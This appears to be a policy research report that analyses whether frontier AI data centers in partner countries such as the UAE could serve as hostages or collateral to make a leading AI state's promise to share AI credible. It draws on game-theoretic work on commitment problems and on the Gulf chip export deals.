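# Frontier AI data centers in partner countries as collateral for promises to share

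## What is the promise, and what would be pledged to back it?

A frontier AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialised chips, on which companies train and run the most advanced AI models. Most of the largest are in the United States, but there are also big ones in Malaysia and elsewhere. Some writers on AI policy suggest that the foreign sites could back a promise made by whichever state is ahead in AI (the *leader*, meaning the state together with its companies). The leader would promise to give other countries access to its AI systems later on, or income from them, or a say over them. This is the *sharing promise*, and a *pledge* is anything the leader hands over, or leaves within someone else's reach, to back it. If the pledge were a data center and the leader broke its promise, the country where the data center stands (the *host state*) could seize it or shut it down.

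To see why anyone would want such an arrangement, suppose the United States leads in AI and is racing China. It needs chips, chipmaking equipment and diplomatic backing from its allies, so it promises them access to whatever it builds if they keep helping. They help, and it wins. By then, giving them access would mean strengthening commercial competitors and handing out military technology. The United States might refuse and face no consequences, because it no longer needs them. A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes roughly this worry, using the example of a United States that produces 99% of world GDP. The argument doesn't require such extreme dominance, only that the allies' help is worth much less to the leader after it wins than before.

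Foreigners can easily be cut off from AI models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company disabled the models for everyone the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW. The government cited national security, and nobody accused it of breaking a promise to share. But foreign users had no say in the decision and no way to keep the models running.

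### Why the leader's word is not enough

Political scientists worked out the logic of this problem while trying to explain war. War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so some bargain should always leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain, called the *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer the bargain, but one of them will have a reason to break it later, and there is no authority above states to enforce it.

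In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value in every period, and state A is getting stronger. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with the higher probability p₂. Once A is strong, it will demand the largest share that state B would concede rather than fight. That share is p₂ + c(1 − δ), where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the current one. A would willingly promise now to demand less later, but B has no reason to believe it, because A would gain nothing by keeping the promise. The only extra A can credibly offer is what it hands over now, which is at most the whole value of the current period. If δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², even that is too little, and B does better to attack before A grows stronger.

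In this model, B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime from a stronger A, rather than a later attack. The bargain can fail even if nobody is greedy or secretive; in Fearon's words, "Lack of trust arises here from the situation". A well-meaning leader therefore faces much the same problem as a ruthless one. Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian fear of Russia's growing power made war likelier, so Russian leaders might have liked to promise that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Everybody could foresee this, so the promise was hardly worth making.

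Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned the argument into a ceiling on what a rising power can credibly promise. Let each period be worth 1, and let V be the value today of all periods together, which comes to 1/(1 − δ). Let L be what the rising power will be able to secure for itself from the next period on, whatever the others do. It will never settle for less than L when the time comes. So the most it can credibly offer today is

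1 + δ(V − L),

that is, all of the present period plus whatever L leaves over from the future. If the other side can get more than this by using its strength now, it will use it.

Some invented numbers illustrate how sharply the ceiling can fall. Let δ be 0.9, so that V is 10, and suppose the leader's partners could secure 3 by using their leverage today. If L is 7, the leader can credibly promise up to 3.7, so a deal is possible. If L is 9.5, the ceiling drops to 1.45, and even a sincere leader cannot credibly promise enough. Powell finds more generally that large, rapid shifts in power prevent bargains in this way, while slower shifts leave room for a deal.

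A theory of war can apply even among allies, because fighting is only one way for the side that is strong today to lock in a share. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and to the ways politicians shield a policy from their successors. Nobody expects Japan or Britain to attack the United States over access to AI, but an AI leader's partners could use their leverage while they have it. In Forethought's version, they threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The leader would very much like to avoid that, so it too would gain from being able to make a promise that others believe.

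A state's reputation might not be enough to back its promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this problem for a similar case, a US promise to its adversaries not to use AI to threaten their survival. Reputation restrains states because others will have chances to punish a breach later, but a state with overwhelming AI might not care much about that. A deposit of money has a similar weakness, since a sum that looks enormous today could look trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Patell and Guest add that officials change, and that their aims may also change once dominance is within reach. They still think a breach would do some harm to the state's reputation. The harm would presumably be greater if the promise were to allies, as voters may mind betraying a friend more than betraying a rival.

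The size of the power shift is also open to doubt. Forethought itself describes an optimistic scenario in which AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, workers, know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain goes abroad. In Powell's terms, L would then stay moderate and an ordinary agreement might hold without a pledge, so the more likely this scenario is, the weaker the case for a pledge.

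Fearon briefly mentions that a rising state may gain by choosing to "transfer away or otherwise limit the sources of its new strength", because the others then have less to fear. His example is the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some as well. One source of a leader's strength in AI is *compute*, the processing capacity of AI chips. If some of the leader's chips are in a host state, the leader would lose them by breaking its promise, so L falls. In the example above, the leader would have to lose assets worth 2.5, a quarter of everything there is to divide, to bring L down from 9.5 to 7 and make a deal possible again. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a token data center would not be enough.

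### What a frontier data center contains

The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in tall racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres high, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth. A rack in an ordinary data center draws around a tenth as much power. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation, or from a power plant on the site, and diesel generators supply backup power during outages. Cables and switches link the chips so that thousands of them can work on one job.

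The site also needs people to build and run it. About 3,000 workers were at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, during construction in July 2025, and a finished site still needs technicians to replace parts and keep the power and cooling running. Such a site is nearly impossible to hide, because its cooling equipment alone is visible in satellite images.

Then there are the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) stresses that chips are physical and their owner can exclude others from using them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. So a host state that takes the building does not automatically get a working model.

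*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which outlines a joint AI project among US allies, describes two ways to share the resulting model: users in the member countries could access it remotely through a central service, or the members could receive the weights. A leader that promises remote access can end it with one order. It cannot recall weights it has already handed over, though it can stop supplying newer ones, and an old model loses much of its value once better models exist.

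Companies use these sites for training and inference. In *training*, a model learns from huge amounts of data, which takes more computation than any other step in developing it. The chips have to exchange data constantly, which is one reason to keep them together. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would mostly go on training each model at a single site for the next two years. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer requests. Many copies can run at once in different places, and distance from the user hardly matters. By Epoch AI's figures, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Chips in a partner country can therefore serve customers in Ohio. This makes compute unusually convenient to pledge, because the leader can keep using it, unlike gold in a foreign vault,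 which earns nothing while it is pledged.

Because chips differ in speed, comparisons need a common unit. An *H100-equivalent* is the amount of computing that one Nvidia H100 chip can do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the conversion:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The divisor is the H100's top speed in a number format common in training. The largest site by this measure in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts it at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, with 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site of that size costs about $36 billion, roughly two thirds of it for servers and networking. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that manufacturers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide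 by late 2025.

Megawatts are the other common measure, and the two can rank sites differently. A site that Amazon owns in New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power than Colossus 2 (1,037 megawatts) but provides only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a treaty that named a fixed number of chips would cover a shrinking share of the total.

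### Who holds the pledge, and for whom

The leader is at least two parties. A government would make the sharing promise, but companies own or rent most of the chips, and the two can have different interests. Forethought even argues that AI companies should welcome data centers abroad because these would give them more bargaining power with Washington. The owner can also be a local company. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, which was not built to secure a sharing promise, and OpenAI is the intended user. If a host state seized a site like that, part of the loss would fall on a local firm.

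The host state has power over the site because it is on the host's territory. The host can send in police to seize the chips, cut the electricity or the data cables, or, as a last resort, destroy the site. Seized chips might be useful to the host, which would make the pledge *collateral*. Destroying them would only hurt the leader, and a pledge that works through such harm is a *hostage*.

Most countries that might want a sharing promise could not host many of the data centers pledged to back it. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's power generation, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Those countries could still host a few very large sites, but many poorer countries could not. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, borrows the terms "Compute North" for the few rich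 countries that have advanced chips under their jurisdiction and "Compute South" for those that must rent them. Many beneficiaries of a promise to share AI with the world would therefore hold no collateral.

The host state would then have to act on their behalf, somewhat like a trustee. If the leader cut off Kenya but kept supplying the host state with everything it promised, the host state would have to risk its own access, and its good relations with the most powerful country in the world, for Kenya's sake. An agreement could oblige it to do so, but that obligation would be another promise, which the host state may not want to keep.

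Even if a host state is willing to seize the data center, the pledge may be weak for two technical reasons. The leader may be able to build the same capacity elsewhere, perhaps before it breaks its promise. Losing the site would then hurt it only for the *recovery time*, the time it takes to regain the compute it had before. The leader may also be capable of *remote disablement*, making chips, software or models abroad stop working without entering the site. It would still lose the use of the data center, but the host state would gain little beyond an expensive building.

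## When does a hostage make a promise believable?

Rulers and criminals have often had to make deals that no court would enforce, and one of their methods was to hand over hostages. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes others, such as drinking wine from the same glass to show that it isn't poisoned. Schelling thought that modern governments, which like to associate peace with trust and good faith, could learn from these methods when trust was missing. Lawyers have studied the problem too, including Kronman (1985) in *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, whose title uses the philosophers' term for a world without a government.

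A powerful state may benefit from making itself easier to hurt, because this can make its promises more believable. Schelling compares this to a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not take it to court for repayment. Schelling also anticipated Fearon's point about rising states, arguing that a country about to acquire an unbeatable weapon may do well to renounce it if it can do so believably.

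### The leader's calculation

Let B be what the leader gains by breaking the sharing promise, L what it loses if the host state acts against the data center, and p the chance, as the leader sees it, that the host state will act. (L meant something else in Powell's formula.) The leader keeps its promise if

p × L > B.

Suppose B is 40, L is 100 and p is 0.5. The expected loss of 50 is more than the gain of 40, so the leader does better to keep the promise. If L falls to 70, the expected loss is only 35 and the leader does better to break it.

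The sociologist Raub (2009) sets out a simple game with the same logic in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. Beforehand, the second player may post a hostage, which it forfeits if it abuses the trust. The hostage makes the second player trustworthy if that player values it more than the gain from cheating. This is the inequality above with p equal to 1, because forfeiture is automatic in this game. A government, by contrast, has to decide to send in the police to seize a data center.

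*The Hostage Problem*, by the economist Friedman, retells a Norse myth in which the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, who doubts that they will free him afterwards. The god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee. The gods leave Fenrir tied up anyway, and Tyr loses the hand. Fenrir was certain to bite, but the gods gained more from keeping him tied up (B) than they lost with Tyr's hand (L), so no value of p was high enough to make their promise believable.

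The other story comes from the English civil war of the twelfth century. John Marshal, who held Newbury Castle, promised King Stephen that he would surrender if no relief arrived within three days, and gave his second son as a hostage. He used the time to bring in supplies and soldiers. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had another son, and the hammer and anvil to make more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. L was low because John thought he could replace what he had pledged, and p was also low. A leader that can build more data centers is in a similar position.

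Stephen had misjudged how much the father cared, and Schelling considers this the main weakness of hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her. The price of a data center is easier to establish than a father's affection. But a similar problem arises when a company owns the site and a government decides whether to keep the promise, because the company's loss deters the government only as far as the government cares about the company.

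### Hostage or collateral

Friedman uses an example about rice to explain why the holder of a pledge should perhaps have no use for it. Suppose you agree to deliver a hundred bushels to me next month, and you worry that I will refuse them when they arrive. I could pay you a deposit, but then you might keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If I leave my eldest son with you instead, I have the same reason to pay, but you gain nothing by keeping him. In this report's terms, the deposit is collateral and the son is a hostage.

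The economist Oliver Williamson applied this reasoning to modern business contracts. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) argues that economists had paid too much attention to threats and too little to the commitments that make exchange possible. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) argues that the better kind of pledge depends on what the pledge is for.

When the holder only wants to find out whether the other party is reliable, the best pledge is one that is useless to the holder. Williamson's example is a king who must send one of two daughters he loves equally as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and her captor would have less reason to invent an excuse for keeping her.

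But when the pledge has to secure performance, Williamson wants the holder to value it too. In his model, a manufacturer spends k on equipment that it can use only for one customer's order, which the customer may later cancel. The customer posts a pledge worth h to itself and αh to the manufacturer, where α lies between 0 and 1. A pure hostage has an α of 0, and cash has an α of 1. If the running cost of production is v and the chance of cancellation is m, the manufacturer breaks even at a price of

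v + (k − mαh)/(1 − m).

The more the pledge is worth to the manufacturer, the less the manufacturer has to charge. Suppose the running cost v is 0.4, k and h are both 0.1, and the finished product is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the customer. With a cash pledge, the price is 0.5 and the customer cancels 40% of the time, exactly when the product is worth less than its running cost. With a pure hostage, which the manufacturer cannot use, the price rises to 0.6, the customer cancels half the time, and its average gain falls from 0.08 to 0.025.

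An AI leader's partners are in a similar position to the manufacturer because they help first and find out later whether the leader keeps its word. If it doesn't, they will want compensation, which the ability to hurt the leader doesn't provide. Raub distinguishes a pledge's compensating effect from its binding effect, which comes from the threat of loss, and reports that compensation considerably increases trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments.

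As in the rice example, the disadvantage of collateral is that the holder may take it without cause. Williamson describes how a holder can provoke a breach, or exploit a technicality, and keep the pledge. Gaps in the contract make this easier, and a sharing promise would have many, since nobody can specify in advance which future models it covers or how soon after release partners should get them. A host state that wanted the chips could probably find a pretext for seizing them.

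This danger also weakens the leader's reason to keep its promise. Let q be the chance that the host state takes the site even though the leader has behaved well. The leader then keeps its promise only if

(p − q) × L > B.

If B is 40, L is 100 and p is 0.5, a q of 0.15 is enough to make the arrangement fail, because the left side is then only 35, which is less than B. Keeping the promise has to make losing the hostage noticeably less likely. For a related reason, Raub finds that people will post only hostages of limited value if bad luck could make them lose the hostage even when they haven't cheated.

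### The host state's calculation

The host state therefore has to want the site enough to take it after a breach, but not so much that it takes it anyway. Let W be what taking the site is worth to the host state, C what taking it costs, including any retaliation by the leader, and G what the host state still expects to receive under the sharing promise. While the leader keeps the promise, taking the site means giving up G, so the host leaves it alone if W is less than C + G. After a complete breach there is no G left to protect, and the host acts if W is greater than C. Both conditions hold only if

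C < W < C + G.

If C is 10 and G is 30, for example, W has to lie between 10 and 40. For a pure hostage, W tends to fall below this range, because destroying a data center brings the host state no compute. The host state would need another motive, such as anger or a wish to be known for carrying out its threats. Friedman suggests that Stephen might have had a better chance of winning the war if he had been the sort of man who would kill the boy. For very valuable collateral, W can fall above the range, and the host state then takes the collateral at the first opportunity.

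The range also assumes that the leader breaks its promise all at once. Suppose W is 20 and the leader withholds a third of the promised benefits. The host state still expects to receive 20. If it seized the site, it would gain 20 but lose the remaining 20 in benefits and incur 10 in costs, so it has no reason to seize it. In this example, the leader could withhold up to two thirds of the benefits without provoking a seizure. Schelling describes the same tactic, in which a party can proceed by small steps when the other side's retaliation "comes only in the large economy size".

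Even after a complete breach, the leader could pay the host state to leave the site alone. Schelling illustrates this possibility with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller now seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000. However, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. With W at 20 and C at 10, the host state gains only 10 by seizing the site, while the leader loses 100. If the leader paid the host state 15 not to seize it, both would be better off, and the leader would have gained 40 from the breach at a cost of 15.

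That payment is at least a small share of the benefits if the promise was to the host state itself, but Kenya gets nothing if the host was acting as its trustee. Schelling mentions two protections against such deals. The man could bet with so many people that the seller would find it too expensive to approach them all, or he could bet with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

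### What a growing lead does to the pledge

As the leader gets further ahead, all three terms in p × L > B can change in ways that make its promise less believable. B rises because exclusive control of a more capable AI is worth more. L falls as the pledged site becomes a smaller part of the leader's compute. (A later section covers how quickly that share has been shrinking.) A leader that lost one of its two sites would have to stop important work, but with fifty sites it could drop whatever mattered least.

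Better AI also makes each chip more productive, so L, the loss of a given site, might grow in absolute terms. But better AI raises B too, and whether the promise is believable depends on how L compares with B. If both grow in line with the value of AI while the pledged share of compute shrinks, L still falls behind B.

The chance that the host state acts could fall too. By then its hospitals and ministries might depend on the leader's models, and the leader would have more ways to punish it. In that case, C rises above W. But the host might still act, because a government that has just lost its promised access has less left to protect, and voters may demand a response. Whether real host states would risk it depends on their circumstances, which are discussed later.

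Suppose B rises from 40 to 60, L falls from 100 to 70 and p falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected loss is now 21, about a third of the gain. Restoring p to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to only 35, still less than the gain. Even if the host state were certain to act, the leader would lose only 10 more than it gained.

The host state can also foresee this. If it expects the leader to break the promise in three years, G contains only three years of benefits, and the host has less reason to leave the site alone in the meantime. It may do better to seize the chips now, before the leader has done anything wrong, while they are new and the leader still needs its allies. This applies Fearon's argument about a weakening state that attacks early to collateral that is visibly losing its force.

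### Mutual hostages

One way to discourage the host state from seizing the site is to have it pledge something in return. Schelling imagines a Cold War version in which every American five-year-old attends kindergarten in Russia. Each new class would arrive before the old one left, so the United States could never launch a nuclear attack without killing its own children. Russian children could go to America in the same way. Schelling then points out that the children could just as well stay at home. On this view, nuclear deterrence is already an exchange of hostages if both countries agree not to build missile defences, because each leaves its whole population exposed to the other's attack.

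The comparison holds only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back, and nothing guarantees this for a data center pledge. If the leader finds a way to do without the site, the host state loses its leverage while the leader keeps its own.

The host state's return pledge, or *counter-pledge*, might be money that it has invested in the leader's country. If the leader would confiscate the money whenever the host acted against the data center, the counter-pledge adds to C, which can help or harm. Suppose, as before, that C is 10 and G is 30, but the site is worth 50 to the host. The host would seize it without cause, because 50 is more than 40. A counter-pledge of 15 raises C to 25, so the host now leaves the site alone while the promise holds (50 is less than 55) but still acts after a breach (50 is more than 25). If the site is worth only 20, however, the same counter-pledge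 stops the host from acting even after a breach, and the leader can break its promise safely. A counter-pledge therefore makes sense only when the host would otherwise seize the data center without cause.

The leader would confiscate the money even if the host state had been right to act. A court could judge whether the host was right, but the arrangement exists because there is no court.

Williamson describes a form of mutual hostage that avoids this. Two companies sell to each other, and each invests in capacity that is useful mainly for supplying the other. Each keeps its own equipment, but that equipment loses much of its value if the trade ends. His main example is petroleum companies that supply each other under long-term exchange agreements.

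In Williamson's illustration, two companies sell goods to each other at a price of 2, and each has running costs of 1. Suppose demand weakens and the goods one company buys become worth slightly less than 2 to it. If it were only a buyer, it would refuse delivery, even though the goods are worth almost twice what they cost to make. But refusing would also end its own sales, on which it earns 1, so it accepts. If the goods become worthless, both companies stop trading, which is the sensible outcome.

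Nobody in this arrangement has to decide whether to punish anyone, because ending the trade itself causes the loss. Ideally, a sharing promise would work the same way, but a leader that stopped sharing its models could keep using the data center and paying for its electricity. Sharing models and buying power are separate transactions unless an agreement ties them together, for instance by making the host's supply of power conditional on the leader's supply of access. Even then, somebody in the host state would have to decide to cut off the power.

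### Using the pledge a little at a time

A sharing promise would have to last for many years, but the host state can seize a data center only once, and after that the leader has no further reason to send anything. The host state therefore has to save seizure for a breach serious enough to justify losing all future benefits, which is why the leader in the earlier example could withhold two thirds of the promised benefits.

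Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, study a related problem in which a strong party demands concessions from a weaker one by threatening war, and neither can bind itself to a promise. A continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes, such a stream can sustain an agreement even when the payments shift the balance of power. If they are risk-averse, a self-enforcing agreement may be impossible. Here, the host state would make the threat, and the leader would provide access to AI in place of payments. A country whose economy runs on that access is unlikely to be risk-neutral.

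Schelling recommends dividing the punishment in the same way. A threat to end all foreign aid to a country may be hard to believe, because it would hurt the donor too. But a threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is believable, and a few such cuts teach the recipient to expect more. Schelling observes that landlords find it easier to shut off a tenant's utilities than to threaten eviction by force. He thinks a similar tactic got de Gaulle's troops out of a province in northern Italy in June 1945, after the French had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act.

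A host state could follow the landlord's example and cut the data center's power for a week. Suppose the leader gives up 4 a year by keeping the promise, the site is worth 10 a year to it, and each year counts for nine tenths of the year before. Over an unlimited future, these amounts add up to the original B of 40 and L of 100. For a single week, they are about 0.08 and 0.19. The leader will resume sharing if it thinks the chance of a week's outage for each week of withheld access is above roughly 40%. This is the same threshold as for seizure, because both amounts shrink by the same factor.

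Cutting the power can raise p, because a week's outage is less provocative than a police raid and the host state can restore the supply if the leader gives way. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the promise survives the fall in L from 100 to 70 that broke it before, since 0.9 × 70 is 63 and B is still 40. The host can also answer a partial breach with a partial outage, so the leader can no longer withhold benefits bit by bit without penalty. But once the site is worth less to the leader than what the leader would gain by breaking the promise, no schedule of outages is severe enough to prevent a breach.

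Small punishments also need a clear standard. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. As Schelling points out, the agency had not set the amount each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could check whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. A host state would need a stated baseline, such as a monthly amount of computing time on the leader's newest model. Otherwise the leader could dispute every outage, and the other beneficiaries couldn't tell whether the host was enforcing the promise or extorting money.

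Another drawback of graduated action is that it warns the leader that the host state is willing to act. During a week's outage, the leader may lose much less than a week's worth of the site's value because it can send users' requests to data centers elsewhere, although it could lose more if the outage interrupts a training run. It can then move its important work out of the country and start building a replacement, so each later outage will hurt it less than the one before.

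## What do the Gulf deals put on foreign soil, and what has happened to it?

No state has yet pledged a data center to back a promise to share AI. The closest case is in the Gulf, where American companies and their Emirati and Saudi partners are building some of the largest AI sites outside the United States. The governments broadly exchanged American chips for investment and for cutting ties with China, not to secure a promise to share. But the deals put compute that Americans use within another state's reach, so parts of the theory can be checked against events.

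### The campus and the chips

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles, and G42 would build it and operate it with several American companies. The compute would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

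The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The United States controls chip exports, so the size of the campus depends on Washington as well as on Emirati money. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites media reports that the UAE may buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would receive one fifth, and American companies operating on the campus would receive the rest. At 500,000 chips a year, it would take five years to install the 2.5 million that the finished campus might hold. When the deal was announced, it was unclear how the American companies would divide their share and what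 role G42 would play in managing chips it did not own.

Export permissions came slowly. In October 2025, Washington approved the first exports, but only for American companies such as Oracle. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 was left out, and a spokesperson insisted that it could safely own advanced chips as well as house them. On 19 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of compute takes about 500,000 chips. By that ratio, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first phase.

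In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into A:5, a more trusted group of countries for export controls (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The change made it easier to export many military and industrial goods to the UAE, but AI chips still need a licence unless the recipients are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned companies), eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42.

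The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become US companies by then or apply again. The American companies on the list have no such expiry date. The UAE may host the chips for decades, but its main AI company can count on buying new ones without a licence for only nine months from the date of the rule.

### How much is running

The first phase of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, said it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026, the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). In late October, G42 still expected the first phase to start in 2026 but had given no date, EconoTimes reported. The UAE Embassy's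 *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts for 2026 and does not explain the difference.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists the site as under construction, with no compute and no power for computing equipment. It projects that the first two buildings would be operational on 1 December. The projection is based on a satellite image taken a year earlier, when the buildings were only partly finished, and on progress at a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which had itself been delayed by more than a year. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts were running.

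The Emirati ambassador to Washington confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy. OpenAI's models also run on chips in Emirati data centers, where they help officials check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a pilot. The pilot shows that OpenAI can already serve its models locally, but not that Stargate UAE has opened.

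Epoch AI expects the first phase to provide 253,000 H100-equivalents and cost $7.6 billion. That is less than 2% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. It estimates that the full gigawatt will provide 2.02 million H100-equivalents and cost $37.9 billion, with completion most likely in January 2028. Compute would grow eightfold while power grows fivefold, because later chips do more computation per watt. The finished cluster would have about 80% more compute than Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2026, although larger sites will probably exist by the time it is finished.

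The completion date is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's faster scenario, construction of eight more 100-megawatt buildings would have started together in December 2025, and the cluster would have been finished by the third quarter of 2027. As of November 2025, there was no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings.

A data center is a weak pledge until late in construction, because the servers and networking equipment, which account for most of the cost, go in last. A host state that seized an almost finished building would get concrete, cooling equipment and a power connection, and the leader would lose little that it was already using. If the leader's partners had to give their help in 2026 and the compute arrived in 2028, they would have no effective pledge for two years, and the leader's position could change a great deal in that time.

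### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI as the user. If this is right, a company in the host state already owns the biggest asset on the site, and the leader's side has only a right to use it.

If G42 shuts OpenAI out of the site, OpenAI loses less as a renter than it would as the owner of the chips, because it no longer has to pay rent. Suppose OpenAI gets compute worth 12 a year from the site and pays G42 9 a year for it. Being shut out would then lose it the difference, 3 a year. If OpenAI had bought the chips itself, it would lose the full 12, because the money it spent on them would be gone. Ignoring running costs, renting cuts the loss by three quarters. In the earlier example, L would fall from 100 to 25. That is less than the 40 gained by breaking the promise, so breaking it would bring a net gain even if the host state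 were certain to act.

These numbers are invented, and they may understate the loss. When compute is scarce, it can be worth much more to OpenAI than the rent, and a sudden interruption could drive customers away. OpenAI may also have paid in advance or guaranteed some of G42's debts, which would put more of its own money at risk. But in general, a leader that rents the pledged compute has less to lose than one that owns it.

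The holder's calculation also changes. G42 can already earn money by renting out the chips, so taking them back gives the UAE only the difference between that rent and the value of using the chips itself. This lowers W, the value of taking the site. It probably also lowers C, the cost of taking it, since a landlord breaking a lease is less provocative than a government confiscating American property. It is therefore unclear whether the UAE would be more or less willing to take the site.

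If any party at Stargate UAE needs a pledge, it may be G42. Like the manufacturer in Williamson's model, it pays for expensive equipment before knowing whether the customer will stay. Chips are less specialised than the equipment Williamson had in mind, because other companies can use them. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI about becoming tenants on the wider campus, though it had no agreements with them at the time. But all five are American, so if the United States told its companies to leave, G42 would lose most of the customers it has been courting.

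The company and the state are also hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In many countries, a government that wanted to use a data center against the leader would first have to overcome the local owner's objections, but in the UAE the owner would probably take part in the decision. That makes a coordinated shutdown easier, but someone with great influence over the decision would lose money from the shutdown.

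American companies might own most of the chips in the rest of the campus. If they received four fifths of the reported annual cap for five years and bought those chips, they would own 2 million of the 2.5 million chips. Seizing them would be a much larger loss for the leader's side than ending OpenAI's lease. But Just Security raises the possibility that G42 will own the entire cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their portion.

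G42 itself might also become American. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. The aim would be to keep G42's access to chips after April 2027. There was no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

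American majority ownership would strengthen the pledge in one respect by raising L, since American shareholders would bear more than half of G42's loss if the UAE seized the chips. But it would also raise C, because the UAE would be acting against a company under American control. Washington wants American ownership so that it can keep control of the technology, though it would also place more American property where a foreign government could take it.

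### What each side promised

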